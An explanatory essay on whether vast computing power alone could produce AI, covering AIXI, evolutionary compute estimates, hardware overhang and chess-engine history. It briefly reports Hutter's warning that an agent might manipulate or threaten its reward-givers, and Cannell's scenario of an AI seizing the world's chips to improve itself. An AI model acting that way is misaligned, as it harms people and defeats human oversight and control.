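Perfect chess would be trivial with unlimited computing power, since a program could examine every possible game. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) contrasts chess with driving a car and surviving in nature, which it says would remain hard because nobody had defined the problem exactly. The paper proposes a definition, an ideal agent called AIXI.

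AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. It does not know the rules of its environment, so it considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far. A program of l bits gets a weight of 1/2^l, which favors simple explanations. AIXI then compares all possible plans for the future:

value of a plan = the sum, over all those programs, of (weight of the program × total reward the plan would earn if that program were the environment)

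AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again. If a light has alternated between on and off a hundred times, AIXI gives far more weight to a short program that alternates forever than to a long one that alternates a hundred times and then does something else. It therefore predicts that the light will probably keep alternating.

A computer can only approximate AIXI, however fast it is. To add up the sum exactly, it would have to determine which programs will eventually produce their next output and which will run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this.

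Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, that considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per turn. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its reward, and on every turn it follows the accepted program with the highest estimate. A turn takes about 2^l × t steps, the same as Levin's search. Before the first turn, AIXItl must check every proof up to some chosen length, which usually takes far longer because the proofs are longer than the programs. AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits whose estimates can be proved sound in this way, but a good program whose merits are hard to prove could still do better.

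Someone still has to supply the reward. A company that wanted AIXItl to run its customer service would have to express good service as a number, and the agent would pursue that number rather than good service. Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening the people who give it.

The agent also needs information that only the environment can provide. Hutter gives the example of a world where the first action leads either to heaven, where every later turn brings a reward, or to hell, where none does. The agent can't know in advance which action leads to heaven, so no amount of computation can guarantee the right choice. In another example, only one of many possible actions earns a reward, and a wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong. An agent facing a lock with a million combinations might have to try them all. At five seconds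 each, that would take 58 days however fast its computer was, unless it knew enough about the lock to simulate it.

A real robot may not survive long enough to learn. Its battery can go flat before it discovers that batteries need charging, so Hutter thinks it must start with some built-in abilities, as animals do. AIXI shows that unlimited computing power would be enough to make good use of a reward and a stream of experience, but computing power does not produce either of them.

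### Replaying evolution

Evolution had both an environment and a test of success, and it produced human intelligence. It could build on partial successes because slightly better animals tend to leave more offspring. Trying every genome would have been impossible. By one rough estimate, between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and even 10^40 different genomes would cover only the possibilities in 133 bits, out of the 6 billion in a human genome. Researchers already know how to write programs that breed candidates and select the better ones, which makes simulated evolution the most plausible brute-force route to intelligence.

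Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation the brains of all our ancestors and their contemporaries performed. The first animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10^16 seconds. She bases the computation per second on nematodes, tiny worms that may number 10^21 at any moment. If each worm's nervous system performs 10,000 FLOP per second, together they perform 10^25. She thinks animals with large brains add a comparable amount, which does not change the order of magnitude. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

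Colossus 2 would need about a trillion years for that. On these figures, the imaginary computer, which is a trillion times faster, could replay the evolution of brains in about a year. Cotra doubts that this is the best guide to what AI requires, since it assumes that human designers can do hardly any better than natural selection starting from a few dozen randomly connected cells.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, count neurons instead. They assume 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiply by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year would require a computer running at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron must be. (Their inputs seem to give about 10^34 at the low end.) Cotra's total, spread over a year, is about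 3×10^33 FLOP per second, which is within their stated range.

Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution also works on immune systems and digestion, keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and often selects against large brains because they use so much energy. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings in computation could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to choose between these figures. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude would shrink Cotra's total to 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 performs in five seconds. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how well people can design the search, although the strict reading was supposed to make design unimportant.

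### Why our own existence is biased evidence

The estimates also assume that a second run of evolution would succeed. Shulman and Bostrom consider that intelligence might be easy to evolve and appear on most planets with life, or so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how hard it is lives on a planet where it did appear. If it is as hard as the second case, 10^41 FLOP is enough for only one attempt, and researchers should expect to need about 10^1000 attempts.

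Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so we can't infer from our own existence how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favor theories on which more observers exist. Someone who started out undecided would then consider easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces that many more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation.

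People who reject the self-indication assumption can look for abilities that evolved more than once, since our existence did not require evolution to repeat itself. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, so octopuses developed memory and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence independently. Moravec relied on such cases in 1976, and they count against the idea that learning and tool use are extraordinarily hard to evolve.

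Intelligence could still be hard to evolve in other ways. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only through immense luck. There may also be a very hard step between a crow's intelligence and a human's. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many of these possible difficulties, but not all of them. That should make people somewhat more confident that a search could find intelligence, though it does not show how many searches would be needed.

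### The cost of a world to evolve in

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's figure covers the animals' brains but not their environment, which a programmer would also have to simulate. Cotra allows each worm only 10,000 FLOP per second for its nervous system, and simulating its body, the soil and the other worms could easily take more than that. If the environment took a thousand times as much computation as the brains, the total would rise to 10^44 FLOP, and the trillionfold machine would need a thousand years.

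The environment may not need to be so realistic. Shulman and Bostrom point out that AI programs often learn in simple games or in worlds made of mathematical symbols, and they think an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning could work better than a copy of nature. Robots could use the real world instead, but events there happen at normal speed, so repeating the important steps might take millions of years.

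An artificial world that takes little computation to simulate still has to select for the right abilities. Nematodes were under pressure to eat and reproduce, and after 600 million years they still cannot do the intellectual work that people value. A designer who wants useful intelligence has to invent tests that simple creatures can begin to pass and that lead step by step to such work. Computing power makes it easier to try out these tests, but someone still has to judge whether the creatures that pass them are useful.

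### What researchers might do with a trillion times more

Researchers with the imaginary computer could start from known methods instead of from worms. Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* describes five projects they could attempt with the ideas of 2020 and up to 10^35 FLOP each. The largest training runs of that time, such as those for GPT-3 and for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used about 10^23 FLOP.

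One project trains a network the size of a human brain on a huge library of games, as well as text and images. In the second, a giant language model works through a task by calling itself many times, with each call handling a small part. The third breeds artificial creatures for intelligence. In the fourth, engineers use a program to invent and test machines in detailed physical simulations, much as NASA once evolved the shape of an antenna. The last starts from a rough brain scan and uses training to fill in what the scan missed.

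All five have a score to improve, but some scores match what people want more closely than others. An antenna that performs well in an accurate simulation is already useful, while a network that wins thousands of games is useful only if its skills carry over to other work. Kokotajlo expects that they would, because networks had improved steadily as they grew larger and he extends that trend.

One critic complained that the huge numbers in the essay have no connection to results. Nobody can say what a system could do by calling its language model 100 million times on a task that it could not do with 100,000 calls. Kokotajlo answered that he had never found a trillion impressive in itself and that his argument rested on the trends, which he accepts could fail. When he wrote, language models had kept improving over about five orders of magnitude, and an older type of network, the LSTM, seems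 to have stopped benefiting from greater size.

Another objection is that the essay's five projects, even if convincing, show forecasters only that twelve extra orders of magnitude would probably be enough, not whether three or six would be. Kokotajlo thinks that a person who becomes confident about twelve should also think it more likely that smaller amounts would be enough. That follows only if the person had no special reason to expect success near the top of the range, and projects designed to use the full 10^35 FLOP do little to settle whether there is such a reason.

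Training Grok 4 took roughly 1,600 times as much compute as training GPT-3, which covers a little over three of the twelve orders of magnitude. A run of 10^35 FLOP would be 200 million times larger than Grok 4's. Developers also improved their methods between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show what more compute alone would have done with the ideas of 2020.

### Whether hard problems rule out strong AI

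Complexity theory has a formal version of Lanier's point that larger problems take disproportionately longer. It classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. Some critics conclude from this theory that even vast computing power would bring only small gains. For many kinds of planning and scheduling, every known method that guarantees the best answer can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, so a far faster computer can handle only slightly larger cases.

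The technologist Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to machines that design better machines. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a mind 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this cannot be right, since the AI could get 100 percent by copying itself.

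Gwern argues more broadly that complexity theory usually describes how hard it is to find exact answers in the worst possible cases, while people mostly need good answers in ordinary ones. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also extremely hard to solve exactly, but programs beat every human player at both without doing so.

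Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculated from 2016 ratings that the best chess program would score about 94 percent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. An AI that made slightly better decisions than its competitors could gain a large lead after many decisions, even if no single problem became much easier for it.

This is a good answer to the claim that complexity theory rules out powerful AI, but it does not make exhaustive search practical. The route through nearly two million cities came from methods that skip almost all the possibilities, and researchers had to invent those methods. Gwern adds that a powerful agent can always use more computers, but extra computers help little when no shortcut is available. A million times more hardware extends Levin's search by only 20 bits.

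Evolution and training have both produced intelligent programs without trying every possible one. If xAI had spent all of Grok 4's training compute on a blind search, it could not have tried every program of 89 bits, which is about eleven characters. xAI got a working language model from the same amount of computation because its training method adjusts the parameters based on each error, and because people had already written the text the model learned from.

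## Hardware overhang: computing capacity that arrives before the software

Nobody knows how long it will take to find the software for human-level AI, and chipmakers will keep adding computing capacity in the meantime, so a hardware overhang could build up. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the term for a situation in which enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems when somebody develops the software for them. Owners could switch their hardware to the new software, so the number of such systems would go from zero to many almost at once. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful systems would be rare at first.

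The size of any overhang depends on how much computing power the software turns out to need. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 have a combined rated speed of about 4×10^22 FLOP per second. They could run 40 million copies of a human-level program that needs 10^15 FLOP per second, which was Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, but only 40 copies of one that needs 10^21.

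People use the word "overhang" for at least three things. Hardware may be idle, or busy with less valuable work, when the software arrives. It may be fully occupied but running algorithms so wasteful that better ones would let the same chips do much more. Or a company may have just finished training a model and can now run a great many copies on the same chips, because training takes far more computing power than running a copy. A shortage of chips is evidence only against idle hardware. Chips can be scarce while the algorithms on them are wasteful, and a company short of chips can still run many copies of a model it has trained.

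### Why the hardware might come first

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave a reason to expect the hardware to arrive before the software. He thought that devising a humanlike program would involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", and that computers would keep improving in the meantime. He therefore expected self-aware machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain, though he granted that a weaker computer might run such a program slowly. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

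Vinge did not say how large the surplus would be, and researchers disagreed about how powerful the brain was. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off before computers matched the brain, and there would be no surplus.

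Failed attempts also require hardware. If a laboratory has to test a thousand brain-sized programs side by side before one works, it already has enough machines to run a thousand copies of the working program.

Shulman and Sandberg took the idea further and asked how suddenly AI would arrive. The day after they presented their paper, Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarized the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

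1. New AI algorithms depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to happen in order, because researchers need the results of one before they can move on to the next.
2. Hardware keeps getting faster and cheaper while researchers look for the missing insights.
3. More hardware makes a finished AI system more effective, because its owners can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.
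4. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. They can expand it only as fast as they get new hardware, so the change is gradual.
5. If the software comes late, its developers can run many copies, or a very fast version, straight away, so the change is abrupt.

The first step describes a serial bottleneck, a stage of work that must wait for the previous one, so adding workers doesn't speed it up. For example, Sandberg said that 10,000 people researching a problem for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people researching it for ten.

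If chip performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years and the software arrives ten years after a machine that can run one copy becomes affordable, the same money will buy enough hardware to run about 60 copies. With a twenty-year delay, it will buy enough for about 3,500.

Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, emphasized speed instead of numbers. A brain runs at a fixed rate, but people can speed up a program by moving it to a faster machine. If software was the bottleneck, as she thought most AI researchers suspected, there might be enough hardware to run the first human-level AI far faster than a human brain.

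Sandberg's evidence for the bottleneck was that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has a unit of intelligence that could show a billionfold improvement. The two researchers also found that better hardware had brought some impressive improvements in areas such as chess, text processing and computer vision, though better software often seemed to bring bigger ones. Experiments are also only partly a serial bottleneck, since a faster computer shortens the run but not the time a researcher spends thinking about the results.

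### Does late AI have to arrive abruptly?

Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive late but smoothly. The position is coherent, though, at least if one expects hardware to cause the delay. Cotra's median date of 2052, for example, rests on the cost of training. If she is right, the first transformative system will strain its developers' budget even in 2052, leaving them little to spare. To judge whether AI will arrive smoothly, a forecaster therefore has to know the cause of the delay as well as the date.

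Late software could also arrive gradually if it comes in useful pieces. Suppose human-level AI needs ten inventions, and each one produces a program people will pay for. Companies would deploy each new program and buy hardware to run it, and everyone else would have time to adjust. An abrupt arrival requires the last invention to turn something nearly useless into something highly capable. Vinge imagined this case, with surprised researchers protesting that all their earlier models were "catatonic" and that they were only adjusting some parameters.

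So far language models have mostly improved in small steps, each of them useful. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen steadily, and companies have sold access to one generation of models while training the next. This fits the gradual scenario in Shulman and Sandberg's argument, in which developers use nearly all the hardware they can afford and improve their systems as they get more. This pattern does not rule out a later jump from a different kind of software.

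If human-level AI comes early, however, its arrival could be more abrupt than they expected. They compare the hardware that exists with the hardware needed to run the first such system. But developers also have to train the system, and training now takes so much computing power that even a company that can barely afford it ends up with enough hardware to run many copies.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

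The size of this surplus can be calculated from five numbers. Three of the values below are made up for this example because developers seldom publish the real ones for their largest models.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5×10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 |
| Length of training | 100 days | Made up |
| Active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token | 10^12 | Made up |
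| Compute to process one token | 2 FLOP per active parameter | One multiplication and one addition |
| Speed of each copy | 10 tokens per second | Made up; about 450 words a minute, three times as fast as speech |

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster of chips must have performed about 5.8×10^19 FLOP per second during training. Each token takes 2×10^12 FLOP, so a copy that writes 10 tokens a second needs 2×10^13 FLOP per second.

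number of copies = 5.8×10^19 ÷ (2×10^13) ≈ 2.9 million

The same cluster could therefore run about three million copies. The number is so large because the model is trained on an enormous amount of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as running the model, because training also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. At that rate, 5×10^26 FLOP is enough to train this model on 83 trillion tokens. One copy writing 10 tokens a second would take more than 260,000 years to produce that much text.

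It follows that the number of copies does not depend on the size of the model. A model twice as large, trained on the same text in the same time, would need a cluster twice as fast, and each copy would also take twice as much compute to run. (This assumes that all of the training consists of reading text. Developers also train models by having them attempt tasks, which changes the ratio.)

Several practical limits lower the figure, including the time it takes to move data in and out of memory. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimated that a high-end graphics chip can do 10^15 arithmetic operations a second but only about 10^12 memory operations. A chip that runs one copy at a time would spend nearly all its time waiting for data. Operators get around this by running many copies together, so the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. But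 the chip must still fetch a separate record of what each copy has read and written, and that record grows as the task goes on.

A comment under Cannell's essay points out that these chips are much better suited to training a model than to running one. During training, the chip can process all the tokens of a text at once because the whole text already exists, whereas a model generating text has to finish each token before it can start the next.

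Copies also spend computing time on text that isn't part of the finished work. An agent that fixes a program may read thousands of lines of code to change three, and a model that reasons before it answers writes many tokens that its user never needs. Suppose, for illustration, that memory delays limit the cluster to a fifth of its training speed, and that a copy writes ten tokens for every one in the finished work. The first assumption reduces the three million copies to about 600,000, and the second reduces their useful output to that of about 60,000 copies that write only finished work. The company will also want some of the cluster for experiments and for training its next model.

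Even 60,000 is a large workforce to gain on the day training ends, so Shulman and Sandberg's early case may be less gradual than they thought. The surplus lets the company run more copies of its existing model, but training a model with ten times the compute in the same 100 days would still require a cluster ten times as fast.

### Whether a much cheaper method exists

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks today's methods waste most of the compute they use, which would make the overhang much larger. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never reach human-level AI and that researchers will eventually find a different method that does. He guesses that a system as capable and as fast as a person will need about one gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run. Its training would take a thousandth of the compute developers were using for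 language models in 2022.

Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm exists and that researchers have yet to discover it. His main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm, though nobody knows how it works. Its design has to fit in the genome and changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us. Yet people with the same basic brain invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

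Byrnes argues that the software could remain undiscovered even though it would make a lot of money. He concedes that a very profitable technology seldom arrives many years after it first became possible, but gives Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as exceptions. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, where the lack of a proof does not show that the proof must be complicated.

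Byrnes expects there to be enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level systems when the method arrives. His earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treated the brain's computation as an upper bound on what such a system needs, and put that bound at 10^14 FLOP per second. If that figure is right, the chips sold by the end of 2025 could already run 400 million of these systems.

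The figure of 400 million copies depends heavily on what counts as matching the brain. One commenter on the essay objected that a gaming card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large, dense tables of numbers, whereas most pairs of neurons are not connected. He estimated that a network with as many connections as the brain would need about 100 cards just to move the data fast enough. If each copy needs 100 times the hardware, the same hardware could run only 4 million copies.

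An engineer who works on AI chips calculated that storing a brain's 68 trillion connections at one byte each would fill the memory of 960 data-center chips and cost perhaps $50 million. At that rate, the world's stock of chips could run only about 20,000 copies.

Byrnes replied that programmers would not have to copy the brain connection by connection. He thought counting synapses probably overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because many synapses may work together as one connection. A chip would use more electricity than a brain, but he did not think that mattered. Even a system that used a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour to power at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. That is a good answer on energy, but the dispute about memory will be hard to settle while nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses.

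Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics programming and neural networks, expects no such surplus. He points to the history of video games. Every few years a much faster console or graphics card came out, and programmers soon wrote software that used nearly everything it could do. The software lagged behind the hardware, but not by decades. Engineers ran out of improvements for the old Atari consoles long ago, and he thinks nobody, however clever, could make those consoles run a modern game engine.

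Cannell also looks at evolution but draws the opposite conclusion from Byrnes. Over hundreds of millions of years, separate lines of animals evolved similar brain circuits, and AI researchers have since rediscovered much the same solutions. He therefore doubts that a far more efficient design remains to be found. He sees ways to improve efficiency by perhaps a few orders of magnitude in places, but expects developers to need much of that gain just to reach human-level AI.

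The video game example is only moderately good evidence, because a game programmer knows what the finished picture should look like and can see whether a trick works. That makes the search much easier than a search for an unknown learning algorithm. A reader of Cannell's essay argued that Einstein did far more for physics than an average person could, with a brain of about the same computing power, and asked why better software couldn't do the same for AI. Cannell answered that science is often a winner-take-all race, in which fame exaggerates differences in ability, but he accepted that some programmers are ten times as productive as others.

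In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell predicted that human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP of training compute, roughly as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and that superintelligence would take far more. Grok 4 was trained with five times the top of that range but did not reach human level. Either developers can still make their methods more efficient, as Cannell could say, or they are using the wrong kind of algorithm, as Byrnes would say.

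Cannell used his range to estimate how quickly an AI system could improve itself if it took over all the world's suitable chips. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million, with a combined capacity of about 10^26 FLOP a day. He assumed that each new level of ability would take ten times the training compute of the last. If human-level AI took 10^26 FLOP to train, the next level would take about ten days on all of those chips.

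Cannell warned that growing hardware would change the estimate, and it has. The world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 3.5×10^27 FLOP a day, 35 times the figure in his estimate. On his assumptions, a week would now be enough for two levels. The scenario still requires one system to seize every chip and train across the planet without losing efficiency, and he thought both unlikely.

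AI companies were short of computing power in 2026, which is good evidence that few suitable chips sit idle. The shortage does not help decide between Byrnes and Cannell, because both would expect it. Byrnes would attribute it to companies running very wasteful methods, and Cannell to intelligence needing a lot of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls each year, which is more informative. Part of the drop comes from cheaper chips and competition. The rest suggests that programs waste a good deal of compute at any given time, but that developers reduce this waste year by year, which has so far kept the surplus from building up and then appearing all at once.

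### Hurrying to avoid an overhang

Sandberg thought a late, abrupt breakthrough would be dangerous. Society would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the systems safe, and the first to have them would gain so much that developers would be tempted to cut corners. To avoid this, he considered slowing down hardware, but asked who would want to slow down Moore's law. He also considered removing the software limits sooner, but presumed that would be very hard.

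Some people concerned about the dangers of AI later used the second remedy to argue for building AI quickly. They argued that if developers always build the most capable AI they can, the best systems will use a large share of the world's computing power. No single discovery could then release thousands of powerful, very fast AI systems, because there would be no spare hardware to run them. Change would be gradual, and people would have time to adapt. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for moving fast, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They reply to it in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

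Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument "pretty bad". They think intelligence probably has thresholds, past which a small improvement has very large effects. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but still too quick for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI system that takes up much of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs. Those could soon lead to a thousand systems smarter than people and thousands of times faster.

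They see plenty of room for such improvements, since a data center draws as much power as a small city while a person runs on about 100 watts. At that rate, the power capacity at New Carlisle would be enough for ten million people. Cannell would object that the comparison proves little, because he thinks the brain is already close to the best design for its energy use, so AI's current inefficiency doesn't show that it could surpass the brain. For an overhang, though, it would be enough if AI systems could get much closer to the brain's efficiency than they are now.

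Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that training can leave a surplus of hardware however quickly developers work. If building an AI system takes more computing power than running it, the hardware used for training can afterward run many copies. The calculation above supports this, even after generous deductions. Faster development can at most prevent idle chips from piling up, and doesn't change the surplus that training leaves.

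Their deepest objection is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their designers want, and that building more capable systems sooner does not solve this. A supporter of faster development could answer that researchers learn more from capable systems than from weak ones, but that argument does not depend on an overhang.

They add that Altman showed the argument was hollow by going on to build far more computing hardware. His conduct exposes a practical weakness in the argument, though it can't refute it. Progress in AI attracts money, which pays for more chips. Developing AI quickly to leave little spare hardware may therefore create much more hardware than there would otherwise have been.

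### What happened after pauses in other technologies

The same worry leads some people to oppose a pause in AI development. If governments banned that development for five years, chips would keep improving, and developers could train much larger systems as soon as the ban ended. Progress might then quickly return to the old trend, and such a jump could be more dangerous than steady growth.

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies. He found no good example of a technology that improved steadily, paused because of an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then quickly caught up to its earlier trend because an input had kept improving.

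The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them from the late 1950s. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast over the next two years, but they never quite reached the old trend before progress paused again. Few people spent much money on the record, so engineers might have adopted the jet engine sooner in a more important field. Discussion of the article raised another partial case, the US Navy between the world wars, but no other great power's navy showed the same pattern.

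Heninger suggests three reasons why such jumps are rare. First, governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Second, a ban drives away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return. Third, a ban on a technology reduces demand for its components. Very fast cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips, so a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips too.

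A reader of AI Impacts' article objected that many technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas the main limit on AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper. The objection is reasonable, but the last of Heninger's reasons weakens it. During a pause in AI, chipmakers would have much less money than they do now to develop better chips, so developers would have less spare hardware when the pause ended.

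Heninger's results are evidence about pauses that governments or wars impose. Shulman and Sandberg were concerned with delays that happen because researchers are stuck, which Heninger deliberately left out of his count. He did come across two such cases. Progress in optical cables stalled between the third and fourth generations because engineers needed three changes to work at the same time, but it quickly caught up with the old trend once they had all three. Particle accelerators also went through slow periods, each of which ended when physicists found a new design. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a field can be stuck for years and then move very quickly once researchers find the missing ideas.

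## Chess, Go and vision: when more computing power helped

### Thirty years at a million instructions per second

Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but by Moravec's account the typical AI program still ran at about 1 million instructions per second.

The computers used for AI research got little faster between the 1960s and 1990, mainly because of money. In the late 1950s the few AI centers had the largest computers of the day. Funding then shrank, and later more researchers had to share it, so as electronics improved, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A computer of roughly the same speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 in 1990. After that, the speed available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998.

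Moravec thought that slow computers had held the field back. If he was right, the failures of early AI are weak evidence against its methods, because researchers could not compare hundreds of variations of a method or train it on thousands of pictures.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that computing power explained so much. He wrote that progress in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had followed the speed of computers, but that many researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need fast machines. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He was conceding much of Hanson's point, since a faster processor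 does not collect knowledge.

Hanson also asked whether it would be better to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have that much power in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He also accepted that if a few researchers suddenly had 100 trillion operations per second, other bottlenecks would limit their progress.

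### How chess programs turn speed into skill

Chess was the main exception to the shortage. Winning programs brought computer companies free publicity, so IBM, Cray and others lent their best machines.

A chess program examines each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, which produces a branching tree of possible games. It scores the position at the end of each branch, for example by counting the pieces, then works backward, assuming that both players choose their best moves. Searching deeper helps because a move that scores well for winning a pawn now may lose the queen two turns later.

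Looking further ahead in a game takes far more computation. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn. Looking four moves ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means scoring a million. A program can skip many of these positions, because once it finds one reply that ruins a move, it need not examine the other replies. If it happens to look at the best moves first, this shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, reduces the million positions to about 2,000.

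The Elo system measures how strong a player is. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 76 percent, and each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In the late 1970s the engineer Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the 2022 paper) had his chess machine Belle play against copies of itself that searched one move deeper. The version that looked three moves ahead scored 4 out of 20 against the one that looked four ahead. Each extra move of depth added roughly 250 Elo points and each doubling of speed roughly 100, though the gains shrank as the machine got stronger.

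Thompson, Ge and Manso found a similar pattern in chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. A player with a 73-point lead can expect to score about 60 percent. In the discussion under Christiano (2021), *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, one experimenter estimated that the gain per doubling falls from about 300 points on very slow machines to 70 at normal speeds and 30 on very fast ones.

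Chess comes close to the strict reading of the question, in which a known method needs only a bigger machine. Claude Shannon described how a computer could play by searching in 1950, but the first full program, in 1957, played terribly. Moravec attributed the improvement over the next forty years to a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. The match did not prove that it was the stronger player overall, and according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best program's rating did not pass the best human's until 2006.

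### A modern program on a 1994 computer

The handful of ideas made a large difference. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tested how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, would have played on old computers. He ran 10,000 matches in which it faced slowed-down versions of itself and several older programs. He varied the number of positions it could examine in a game, then used old speed tests to work out which computers could have examined that many in a tournament.

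Stockfish still matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850 when run at 68 million instructions per second. A common desktop processor of 1994, the 100-megahertz Intel 486, ran at about 70 million. With the right software, a desktop computer could have played at the world champion's level three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him. Hippke estimated that Stockfish's advantage over the programs of the time was equivalent to ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

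The gap with Deep Blue itself looks even larger. By Moravec's estimate, its chess hardware was about 44,000 times as fast as Stockfish needed. The comparison is rough because he converted the work of special-purpose chips into ordinary instructions.

So chess had a large hardware overhang in 1994, but the result doesn't mean that anyone could have written Stockfish then. Hippke let the program use a modern amount of memory. Christiano also points out that developers gained some of the knowledge built into modern programs by having large computers play huge numbers of games. He therefore separates three sources of progress: bigger computers, better software, and software that suits bigger computers. To tell them apart, he proposed running a new program on an old machine and an old program on a new one.

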